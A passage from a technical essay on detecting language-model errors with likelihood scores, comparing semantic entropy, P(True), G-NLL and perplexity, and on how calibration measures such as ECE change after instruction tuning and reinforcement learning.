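Another possible explanation is that the questions were strangely worded. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these, which suggests that the misconceptions were the main cause. We can't infer from these results how often likelihood favours falsehoods in general, because for 437 of the questions, the team had thrown out candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

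The true and false reference answers also differ in style, which matters for any likelihood score because a detector could do well by responding to style. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, matched for length and format where possible.

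The new version may still contain clues to which answers are true. In *Judging by the cover*, a classifier distinguishes its true answers from its false ones without seeing the question, using six surface features that include length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation changes likelihood for reasons unrelated to truth, so a likelihood score could gain or lose accuracy on this test just because one kind of answer contains "not" more often.

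Evans and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, probably comes close to human performance on the new version. The prompt includes both answers, and the model has to pick the correct one. This doesn't measure how likely each answer is as text, so the result doesn't show that the true answers have become more likely than the false ones.

### Phrases that are common in the training data

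Rare words and popular misconceptions both involve how often people write something, which can be measured more directly by counting phrases in the training data. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, did this for RedPajama, a family of models whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They indexed nearly all of this text to look up how often any short sequence of tokens occurred. They then had the models answer questions from three datasets and compared the counts with whether the answers were right.

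The counts alone only weakly predicted whether an answer was right. On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's phrases had an AUROC of about 0.6, and the average log-probability of the answer did better than any count. Very common answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or formulaic text. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be the names of real things, and those with higher counts were more likely to be right.

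Adding the counts to log-probability helped modestly. On a balanced test set from TriviaQA, a threshold on log-probability classified 76.2 percent of answers correctly, and the best classifier with counts reached 78.1 percent. The gain on a second set, NQ-Open, was larger, from 64.2 to 73.3 percent, but accuracy there varied so much between runs that I wouldn't rely on that gain.

These were the models' own answers, so the study doesn't directly test sentences written by someone else. But it shows that frequency in the training data, from which a model learns its probabilities, is a poor substitute for truth.

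### Comparing a statement with a rival

One way to remove the effect of rare words is to compare the statement s with a rival s′ that differs in as few words as possible:

D = ln P(s) − ln P(s′)

"The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The city of Bhopal is in Chile" have the same tokens before the country, so their log-probabilities cancel and the rarity of "Bhopal" doesn't affect D. D depends only on how much more likely "India" is than "Chile" at the end, which still includes any general tendency to write "India" more often.

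This repair fails on negated statements. With the made-up probabilities above, the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" scores higher than the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Vietnam" by ln(0.10 / 0.0047), or about 3.1. The comparison removes other sources of variation but keeps the misleading association, so it could make the errors more consistent.

A statement could instead be compared with its own negation, but people write "is in" far more often than "is not in". Suppose that after "The city of Paris is", the model gives "in" a probability of 0.2 and "not in" a probability of 0.001. Suppose also that it gives "Vietnam" a probability of 0.0001 after "is in" and 0.0047 after "is not in". The false sentence "is in Vietnam" then gets 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002, while the true "is not in Vietnam" gets 0.001 × 0.0047 = 0.0000047. The false sentence scores about four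 times higher because "not in" is so improbable. The hand-washing example avoids this problem because "helps" and "prevents" are both ordinary verbs.

### Subtracting the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no rival. They measure how much the question x raises the probability of the answer y, compared with a short generic prompt:

PMI_DC = ln P(y | x) − ln P(y | x_domain)

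The name stands for domain conditional pointwise mutual information. For one set of common-sense questions, the generic prompt x_domain was "? the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.00001 after the question about water and 0.0000001 after the generic prompt, while "Puddle" has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00002. "Puddle" is more likely after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" scores higher with the correction because it is 100 times as likely after the question as after the generic prompt, compared with 5 times for "Puddle".

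With the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, and it was the best or tied for best method on 10 of 16 test sets. But it lowered accuracy on an easier set of science questions from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Many correct options there were stock phrases, so the correction removed a useful clue, their high prior probability.

Later work narrowed the case for using the correction. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that it helped when the prompt didn't list the options. For models that did better with the options listed, it generally lowered accuracy. Competing wordings are also less of a problem when the options are listed. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other wordings. Even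 if every one of them means "puddle", the total for that answer is 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction penalises an answer that fits many questions.

The correction doesn't fix negation either. For the question "The city of Paris is not in", the generic prompt could be "The city is not in". If the probability after the generic prompt is 0.02 for "France" and 0.005 for "Vietnam", the corrected scores are ln(0.10 / 0.02) = 1.6 for "France" and ln(0.0047 / 0.005) = −0.06 for "Vietnam". The false sentence still scores higher because the correction measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, and "Paris" raises the probability of "France" with or without "not". Misconceptions cause the same problem because a question about smashing a mirror makes "seven years of bad luck" far more likely than it would be otherwise.

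Subtracting the log-probability of the same ending in the affirmative sentence would rank the true statement above the false one in this example. If "France" has a probability of 0.95 after "The city of Paris is in", adding "not" lowers its log-probability by 2.3 and raises that of "Vietnam" by 3.9. But someone has to recognise the negation and write the affirmative version. Most of the difference between the two adjusted scores comes from the affirmative sentence, so it would be simpler to score that sentence and reverse the verdict.

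## Output scores that try to remove the effect of wording

A model may give an answer low probability because it is unsure of the fact, or because it could have phrased the same fact in other ways. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model's possible replies are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "Rome" with 0.2. The log-probability of "It's Paris" is −1.20, not much higher than the −1.61 for "Rome". But the two replies that name Paris have a total probability of 0.8, so the log-probability of the claim itself is −0.22. Several methods try to estimate the model's uncertainty about the claim more closely, still using only its outputs.

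### Changing the weight of each token

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced TokenSAR in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*. As described earlier, this score weights each token by how much removing it changes the meaning. They measured that change, or relevance, with a small model, RoBERTa-large. In answers by OPT-13b, an open-weight model, most tokens had low relevance, and these tokens together contributed more to the negative log-probability than the relevant ones did. Scoring a 20-token answer takes 20 comparisons by the small model and no further text from the large one.

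Relevance weights improved detection only slightly. Duan and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on two question sets, averaging each score over five sampled answers. AUROC averaged 0.678 with relevance weights, 0.675 with the plain sum and 0.644 with the mean. On models without instruction training, where they used a looser rule for counting an answer as correct, it was 0.715 with the weights, 0.712 with the mean and 0.643 with the sum. Using the weights removes the need to choose between the sum and the mean, but improves on the better of the two by only 0.003 in each case. Ielanskyi and colleagues later found that adjusting token likelihoods for semantic importance seemed to make detection worse in most of their settings.

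One problem is that a token's relevance doesn't explain why it was improbable. A model could split its probability between "Sydney" and "Canberra", or between "film" and "movie". All four words matter to the meaning, but only the first split involves uncertainty about a fact.

Claim-conditioned probability is designed to remove the effect of wording by examining what the model could have written instead. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty at each step of generation: what kind of claim to make, which words to use for it, and what information to give. The method is designed to remove the first two, which are irrelevant to fact-checking.

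Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and its candidates for the last word were "Warsaw" (0.35), "Poland" (0.15), "1867" (0.40) and "Paris" (0.10). "1867" would make a different kind of claim, about a date, so it drops out. "Poland" is a broader term for the same place, so its probability counts towards the claim. The result is

(0.35 + 0.15) / (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.83

compared with a plain probability of 0.35 for "Warsaw".

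This method requires no extra answers from the language model, but it needs the probabilities of several candidates at each position and a way to sort them, such as a smaller model that judges whether one text entails or contradicts another. Sorting is difficult when a candidate is a fragment of a word. The score is still conditional on the earlier text, so if the model states something false and repeats it later, the repetition can look nearly certain.

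### Entropy over whole answers

Another approach is to sample several answers and measure how much they vary. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, studied uncertainty over complete sequences as well as single tokens, using ensembles of models for translation and speech recognition. Work on chat models usually samples repeatedly from one model instead. For N sampled answers a_1 … a_N to a prompt x, the estimated sequence entropy is

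H ≈ −(ln p(a_1 | x) + … + ln p(a_N | x)) / N

The exact value for the three replies about France is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03.

The model typically has to write five or ten extra answers to each question, but the score no longer depends on which answer it happened to produce. Still, about half of the entropy of 1.03 comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Longer answers also raise the entropy. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length counters this, but predictable filler words once again hide the model's uncertainty about a name.

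### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to remove the part that comes from wording, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it more widely in 2024. After sampling, a second model checks whether two answers entail each other, given the question. If the entailment holds in both directions, the answers go into the same group. Each group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and the score is the entropy over groups. With "Paris" and "It's Paris" together, this is

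−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

A discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples instead. If eight out of ten answers name Paris, the result is again 0.50. This version needs only text, so it works with commercial models that don't return log-probabilities.

Besides generating ten extra answers, the method needs 90 checks by the second model to compare every pair in both directions. Duan and colleagues timed a version with five answers on Vicuna-13b, an open-weight chat model. Generating the answers and computing their probabilities took 5.28 seconds per question, and grouping them took another 1.5 seconds.

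A small number of samples can easily miss an alternative. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.2, ten samples will all miss it 11 percent of the time, and five samples will all miss it 33 percent of the time. The discrete score is then 0, as it would be for a model that always says Paris.

Grouping also causes errors. Duan and colleagues examined longer answers to 120 questions by hand and judged about 37 percent of the entailment predictions undesirable. Even a perfect check would put "Paris" and "a city in France" in separate groups, because the second doesn't entail the first. Their alternative, SentSAR, replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. It takes each answer's probability and adds the probabilities of the other samples, weighted by how similar they are to that answer. In the simplest case, if the two Paris replies had a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to "Rome", each would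 get 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. In practice, they multiplied the added part by 1,000, so the score depends mostly on agreement with other samples. On the four instruction-tuned models, SentSAR had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.653 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did worse there than the plain sequence entropy it was meant to improve.

Semantic entropy is computed for the question, so the score is 0.50 whether the user sees "Paris" or "Rome". The probability of the group containing the answer, 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "Rome", would distinguish them. Neither score can detect a mistake that the model makes in every sample.

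### Asking the model to grade its own answer

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores every answer by the probability of the same word, "True", rather than the probability of the answer's own words. In the procedure that *Shaking to Reveal* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the researcher gives the model the question and its answer, adds "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False The proposed answer is", and records the probability of "True" as the continuation. "Paris" and "It's Paris" could both get 0.9, even though the model was less likely to write the second. The model has to process one more prompt but doesn't have to write another answer.

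The method relies on the model giving "True" a higher probability after correct answers than after false ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably give "True" a high probability when prompted to check it. The model might also favor "True" whatever the proposed answer is. If this raised every score by the same amount, AUROC wouldn't change, but if it raised scores more on some topics than on others, it would affect the ranking.

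Recent results for P(True) are weak. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. P(True) had a lower AUROC than perplexity in five of the six model-dataset combinations, and averaged 0.552 against perplexity's 0.595. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested more kinds of task, including code, and P(True) did not do notably well on any of them. It could do better with more capable models, since small models may be bad at checking answers.

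### The argument for a single greedy answer

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) argues that one answer is enough if it is the model's most likely one. The argument starts from scoring rules, which penalize a predicted distribution according to the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for outcome a is −ln p(a). If the outcomes come from the model's own distribution, the average penalty is the sequence entropy, which is 1.03 in the Paris example.

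The zero-one rule has a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the most likely answer, a*, and 1 otherwise. Its average is

1 − p(a*)

or 0.5 in the example. Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster can't lower the expected penalty by reporting anything other than the true distribution. Entropy is therefore not the only measure of uncertainty with a theoretical basis. The negative log-probability of a* puts questions in the same order as 1 − p(a*), and G-NLL, their score for the greedy answer, approximates it.

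They also argue that the most likely answer is easier to find than the entropy is to estimate. Entropy is an average over all possible answers, including rare ones with very low log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities span a range r and the samples come from the model itself, then

N ≥ r² / (2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

samples are enough to estimate the entropy to within ε with probability 1 − δ. For a range of 10, an error of 0.5 and 95 percent confidence, that is 738 samples. Getting within 0.5 of the highest log-probability only requires drawing one answer that is nearly as likely as the best. If such answers hold half of the probability, six samples are enough. The bound for entropy is a worst case, so fewer samples will often do. But in simulations with artificial distributions small enough to compute exactly, entropy estimates still varied a lot between runs, while greedy decoding usually came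 close to the true maximum.

They then compared G-NLL with entropy methods that used ten samples, on six versions of two open-weight model families and three question sets. Across 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method, G-NLL had the highest average AUROC, 0.721, and came first in 13. Discrete semantic entropy averaged 0.707, ordinary semantic entropy 0.690 and sequence entropy 0.677. Scoring one randomly sampled answer worked significantly worse than scoring the greedy one, and beam search was only slightly better than greedy decoding.

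G-NLL's advantage was less consistent in the settings closest to ordinary use. When the models answered in full sentences, G-NLL averaged 0.62 and discrete semantic entropy averaged 0.61, and each scored higher for three of the six models. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, the largest assistant model in the test, a version of semantic entropy did better than G-NLL in all three settings, although two of the gaps were no more than 0.01.

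G-NLL doesn't remove the effect of wording, as Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge. In the Paris example it is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the model instead gave 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.5 to "Rome", G-NLL would still be 0.69, although the model would be evenly split on the fact. G-NLL probably works as well as it does on these tests because a prompt that asks for a short phrase allows few different wordings. It also scores the same answer that the graders mark as right or wrong, whereas the entropy methods measure the spread of other samples.

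### Whether extra answers are worth the cost

The case for semantic entropy came from the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, in which it clearly beat plain entropy. Aichberger and colleagues point out that this study, like several others, didn't include a score based on a single answer. The study therefore showed that grouping samples helped, but not that sampling was necessary.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compared single-answer and multiple-answer scores for ten models on eight question sets. They present Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini as representative examples. The table below gives the results for these two models, along with results from Aichberger and colleagues and from Kong and colleagues. The last three rows show simple averages over question sets and models.

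| Test | One answer | Semantic entropy | Discrete version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues, 18 settings | 0.721 (G-NLL) | 0.690 | 0.707 |
| Villani and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 0.660 (perplexity) | 0.637 | 0.655 |
| Villani and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0.674 (perplexity) | 0.578 | 0.624 |
| Kong and colleagues, three 7B models | 0.595 (perplexity) | 0.644 | not tested |

With GPT-4o-mini, perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight question sets, at a fraction of the cost. A more elaborate sampling method, kernel language entropy, uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of groups. It averaged 0.675 with Llama-3-8B, slightly above perplexity, but only 0.640 with GPT-4o-mini. (Perplexity and mean token entropy have identical AUROCs in all the results for these two models, so Villani and colleagues may have computed perplexity from the entropies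 instead of from the chosen tokens. Either way, it takes one answer.)

Kong and colleagues found the opposite, with semantic entropy ahead of perplexity in all six combinations. Their table appears to contain a copying error, since several baselines have exactly the same AUROC on two other question sets. But Kong and colleagues were proposing a classifier that uses the model's internals, so they had no obvious stake in whether sampling several answers beats scoring one, whereas Aichberger and colleagues and Villani and colleagues were both proposing scores that need only one answer.

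Villani and colleagues compare an answer's mean and maximum token entropy with the token entropies in a reference set of answers, then combine the two results into one score. This score improved on perplexity by only about 0.005 for both models. They built the reference set from the same 500 answers they used for testing, so even this small gain may not appear on new questions.

Ielanskyi and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of sampling, even though their team includes all three researchers who wrote the G-NLL paper. They counted how often each method ranked among the top three on question-answering tests. Length-normalised semantic entropy did so 56 percent of the time, SentSAR 44 percent and G-NLL 38 percent. Ordinary semantic entropy did so only 12.5 percent of the time, less often than a score that just measured the answer's length (31 percent). The ranking also depended on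 how answers were marked as correct. Outside question answering, simple scores were often competitive, and G-NLL did well on longer pieces of code.

These results don't justify generating ten extra answers by default when a model returns log-probabilities and the answers are short. The greedy answer's likelihood is about as good on average, and when sampling does better, the gain is usually a few hundredths of AUROC. The best sampling method also varies by study, so someone who picks one in advance may not get even that gain.

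Sampling is easier to justify for reasoning models. In the earlier example, where three in ten chains of reasoning led to "Sydney", the final answer's likelihood didn't reflect the model's uncertainty. Ten complete runs would show it, since about three would answer "Sydney" and seven "Canberra", giving a discrete semantic entropy of 0.61. This works even if the company hides the log-probabilities. But each sample requires a new chain of reasoning, so ten samples take about ten times as much computation as the answer being checked.

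## Calibration and the choice of a threshold

A likelihood score ranks answers, but anyone who wants to check or withhold the doubtful ones also has to choose a threshold. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. It is easier to find if answers to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 are right about 90 percent of the time.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts n answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

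ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. If 600 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 85 percent of them are right, and the other 400 average 0.60 with 55 percent right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A constant score can be perfectly calibrated, so a low ECE is not evidence of good ranking. A score can also rank answers perfectly and have a high ECE. If 100 of 1,000 answers are false, a score that gives 0.2 to every correct answer and 0.1 to every false one has an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0.73. This score is far more useful than a constant one, because a few labelled answers are enough to learn that 0.2 means correct and 0.1 means false, while a constant score can't separate correct answers from false ones however many are labelled.

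ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.6 and are all correct, and the other half have confidence 0.9 but only half of them are correct. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, confidence and accuracy both average 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With two bins, one for each half, it is 0.4. Moore and colleagues used a method called ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This reduces the bias from choosing the number of bins arbitrarily. But the method assumes that more confident answers are more often correct, so in this example it would stop at one bin and give an ECE of 0.

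For a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. For free text, many researchers use the exponential of the mean log-probability, although there is no particular reason for that number to match accuracy.

### Recalibrating a score

Poor calibration is cheap to repair if labelled answers are available. One standard repair fits a logistic curve to the score, here the mean log-probability M:

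q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bM)))

With a = 2 and b = 3, a mean of −0.30 gives q = 0.75 and a mean of −0.65 gives q = 0.51. If b is positive, a higher M always gives a higher q, so the answers stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

Changing the softmax temperature can change how answers rank, because it acts on each token before the log-probabilities are added. For example, suppose the model has only two options at each step and gives the two tokens of one answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a product of 0.45. It gives both tokens of a second answer a probability of 0.7, a product of 0.49. A temperature of 2 changes 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.7 to about 0.60, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The products become 0.375 and about 0.365, so the first answer now ranks higher.

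With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how even one-token answers rank by probability. At a temperature of 0.5, a token with probability 0.5 and one equally likely alternative stays at 0.5, but a token with probability 0.45 and eleven alternatives at 0.05 each rises to 0.88. Someone who tunes the temperature to lower ECE should therefore measure AUROC again afterwards.

### How many flags are right

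Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are false, and that a threshold catches 60 percent of the false ones while flagging 20 percent of the correct ones. The detector then raises 60 right flags and 180 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 25 percent. In general, if π is the share of answers that are false,

precision = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

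The same detector at the same threshold gives very different results as errors become rarer:

| False answers per 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 20 | 12 | 196 | 6% |

Benchmarks often use questions that a model gets wrong a third or half of the time, so precision measured on them will be higher than in a product whose users mostly ask easier questions.

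A precision of 25 percent can still be useful. A person who checks the flagged answers reads four to find one error, compared with ten if they picked answers at random. Of the 760 unflagged answers, 40 are false, so showing only these lowers the error rate from 10 to about 5 percent. But withholding the flagged answers also removes three true answers for every false one.

This detector is also better than most likelihood scores. If the scores of correct and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, its catch and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78. G-NLL averaged 0.72 in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues. A detector with that AUROC and the same false-alarm rate would catch about 49 of the 100 errors.

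With calibrated probabilities, the threshold follows from the costs. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model in the prompt that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. If a mistake costs nine times as much as a correct answer earns, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. (For t = 0.75 they give the penalty as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) If the probabilities are badly calibrated, a cut at 0.9 won't have the intended effect, and someone has to choose the threshold on labelled answers from the same model and the same kind of question.

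### Why a calibrated model must make some errors

As described earlier, Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model must generate many errors if a threshold on its own likelihood is a poor classifier of valid statements and errors. The full version of the theorem covers prompts. For each prompt c, let V_c be the valid responses and E_c the plausible errors. The classifier labels response r valid if p̂(r | c), the model's probability for it, exceeds 1/min_c|E_c|. The bound is

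err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max_c|V_c| / min_c|E_c| − δ

where err is again the model's error rate and err_iiv the classifier's error rate on the half-and-half mixture. The calibration term is

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

where A is the set of all prompt–response pairs above the threshold, p̂(A) is the share of the model's own output that falls in A, and p(A) is the share of the training text that does. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors.

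The proof is short in the version without prompts. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each gives a lower bound on how often the model generates errors. When the classifier labels an error valid, the model has given that error a probability above 1/|E|. If a fifth of all possible errors are above this threshold, the model must assign them more than a fifth of its probability in total. Valid text that the classifier rejects lies at or below the threshold. If 30 percent of the training text is there, then 30 percent of the model's output must be too, to within δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake affects only half of the mixture.

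For the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 49 percent of the time and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.49 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 96 percent.

The argument for a small δ starts from pretraining, which minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p̂(x) over the training text. If we multiply the model's probability for everything in A, the set above the threshold, by a factor s and rescale so that the total is still 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. If 70 percent of the training text but only 60 percent of the model's output is above the threshold, raising s a little would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment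 should end up with a small δ.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration because δ concerns a single threshold, while ECE covers all of them. A model that gave every possible string the same probability would have a δ of 0 without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The theorem doesn't imply that errors are inevitable. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

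A second theorem replaces the classifier's error rate with something that can be counted. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, let sr be the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99 percent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min_c|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this bound as an error rate of at least 20 percent if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data. That holds approximately for very large N. Before subtracting δ, the bound is 18 percent with N at 100 million training examples, but 8 percent with N at one million.

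By the first theorem, a calibrated model that gets only 4 percent of birthdays wrong must, with the same small terms as before, misclassify less than 3 percent of the mixture. This doesn't guarantee that likelihood scores will detect the model's own errors, because the errors in the mixture are random dates, most of which the model would never write. A detector has to catch the wrong dates that the model gives enough probability to write.

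### Calibration after post-training

The argument for a small δ applies only while the model minimises cross-entropy on its training text, and post-training changes the objective. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted accuracy against probability on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it was less so afterwards.

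More recent measurements mostly agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, using the exponential of the mean log-probability as confidence. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the paper's counts, show what share of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong.

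| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Wrong at 0.95 or above, base | Wrong at 0.95 or above, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 4% | 23% |

If a model is calibrated, no more than 5 percent of the answers it gives a confidence of at least 0.95 should be wrong. All five base models meet that standard, but none of the tuned models do. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of these errors grew by a factor of 10 to 35 with tuning. Part of that growth occurred because the tuned models gave far more answers, right or wrong, a confidence that high.

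They attribute most of the increase to the change in the model's weights, but their own test of this is less clear. They ran three of the tuned models without chat formatting, using the same plain prompts as for the base models. For LLaMA, the base model made 18 errors above 0.95, while the tuned model made 637 with chat formatting and 108 without it. The new weights alone therefore explain about 15 percent of the increase for LLaMA, compared with 34 percent for Qwen3-8B and 51 percent for Mistral-7B. The exact multiples aren't reliable, because their two sets of results give different counts for the Qwen3-8B base model, with 50 such errors in one and 92 in the other. Chat formatting may also encourage full sentences, whose filler words raise the average.

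A model's calibration can get worse without its score getting worse at ranking answers. At a threshold of 0.95, the LLaMA base model's score flags 99.6 percent of its errors but also 89 percent of its correct answers. For the tuned model, the figures are 95 and 51 percent. As a yes-or-no detector at that threshold, the score has an AUROC of 0.56 for the base model and 0.72 for the tuned one. The base model would probably do much better with a lower threshold, so tuning may not have improved the ranking. Still, the tuned model's score is clearly informative despite an ECE of 0.262. The example also shows that a threshold can transfer badly between two versions of the same model.

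Moore and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration on multiple-choice questions across 15 pairs of base and tuned models, but on open-ended questions some of their measures improved after tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

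### Which kind of training is responsible

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not train a model to stay calibrated. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and the model picks A with probability q. Its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The cross-entropy loss, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.7.

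Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared two training objectives on three sizes of Qwen3. Supervised fine-tuning applies the cross-entropy loss to the correct option. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples several responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards. On common-sense questions, the largest model started with 80.5 percent accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.8 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.3 percent and lowered ECE to 6.0 points, while GRPO raised accuracy to 83.8 percent and lowered ECE to 14.8 points.

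The models already gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1 before GRPO, so GRPO didn't cause the overconfidence here. When confidence is always near 1, ECE is close to the error rate, and on these questions the two were within three points for every model size, before and after GRPO. The small improvement in ECE came from better accuracy.

In other experiments, reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model's calibration error on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362 as its average confidence increased. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used the same data to train Qwen3-4B in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, made calibration worse.

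Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. In the experiments above, the researchers tested models on the kind of task the models had been trained on. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised training on general instructions made calibration worse on other tasks. Label smoothing, which trains the model to assign slightly less than full probability to each target token, reduced the damage with little loss of accuracy.

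Post-training also makes text more predictable when no facts are involved. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of likely continuations at each step, while OLMo-2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by 42.3 percent during supervised fine-tuning and 20.5 percent during DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the drops were 14.9 percent and 25.6 percent. A tuned model may therefore assign higher probability to its answers partly because it writes in a narrower style.

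*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a remedy that changes the reward. The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward includes a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70 percent of the time then does best by stating 0.7. The method improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, but it calibrates the stated confidence, so a detector that reads token probabilities wouldn't necessarily benefit.

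### Reasoning before the answer

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the model assigned "Sydney" a probability close to 1 after its reasoning had reached that answer. Several experiments have tested whether reasoning has this effect in practice.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer more than 15,000 questions, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. It fell slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, because reasoning also made the answers more accurate. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, ECE got worse for all seven models, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09).

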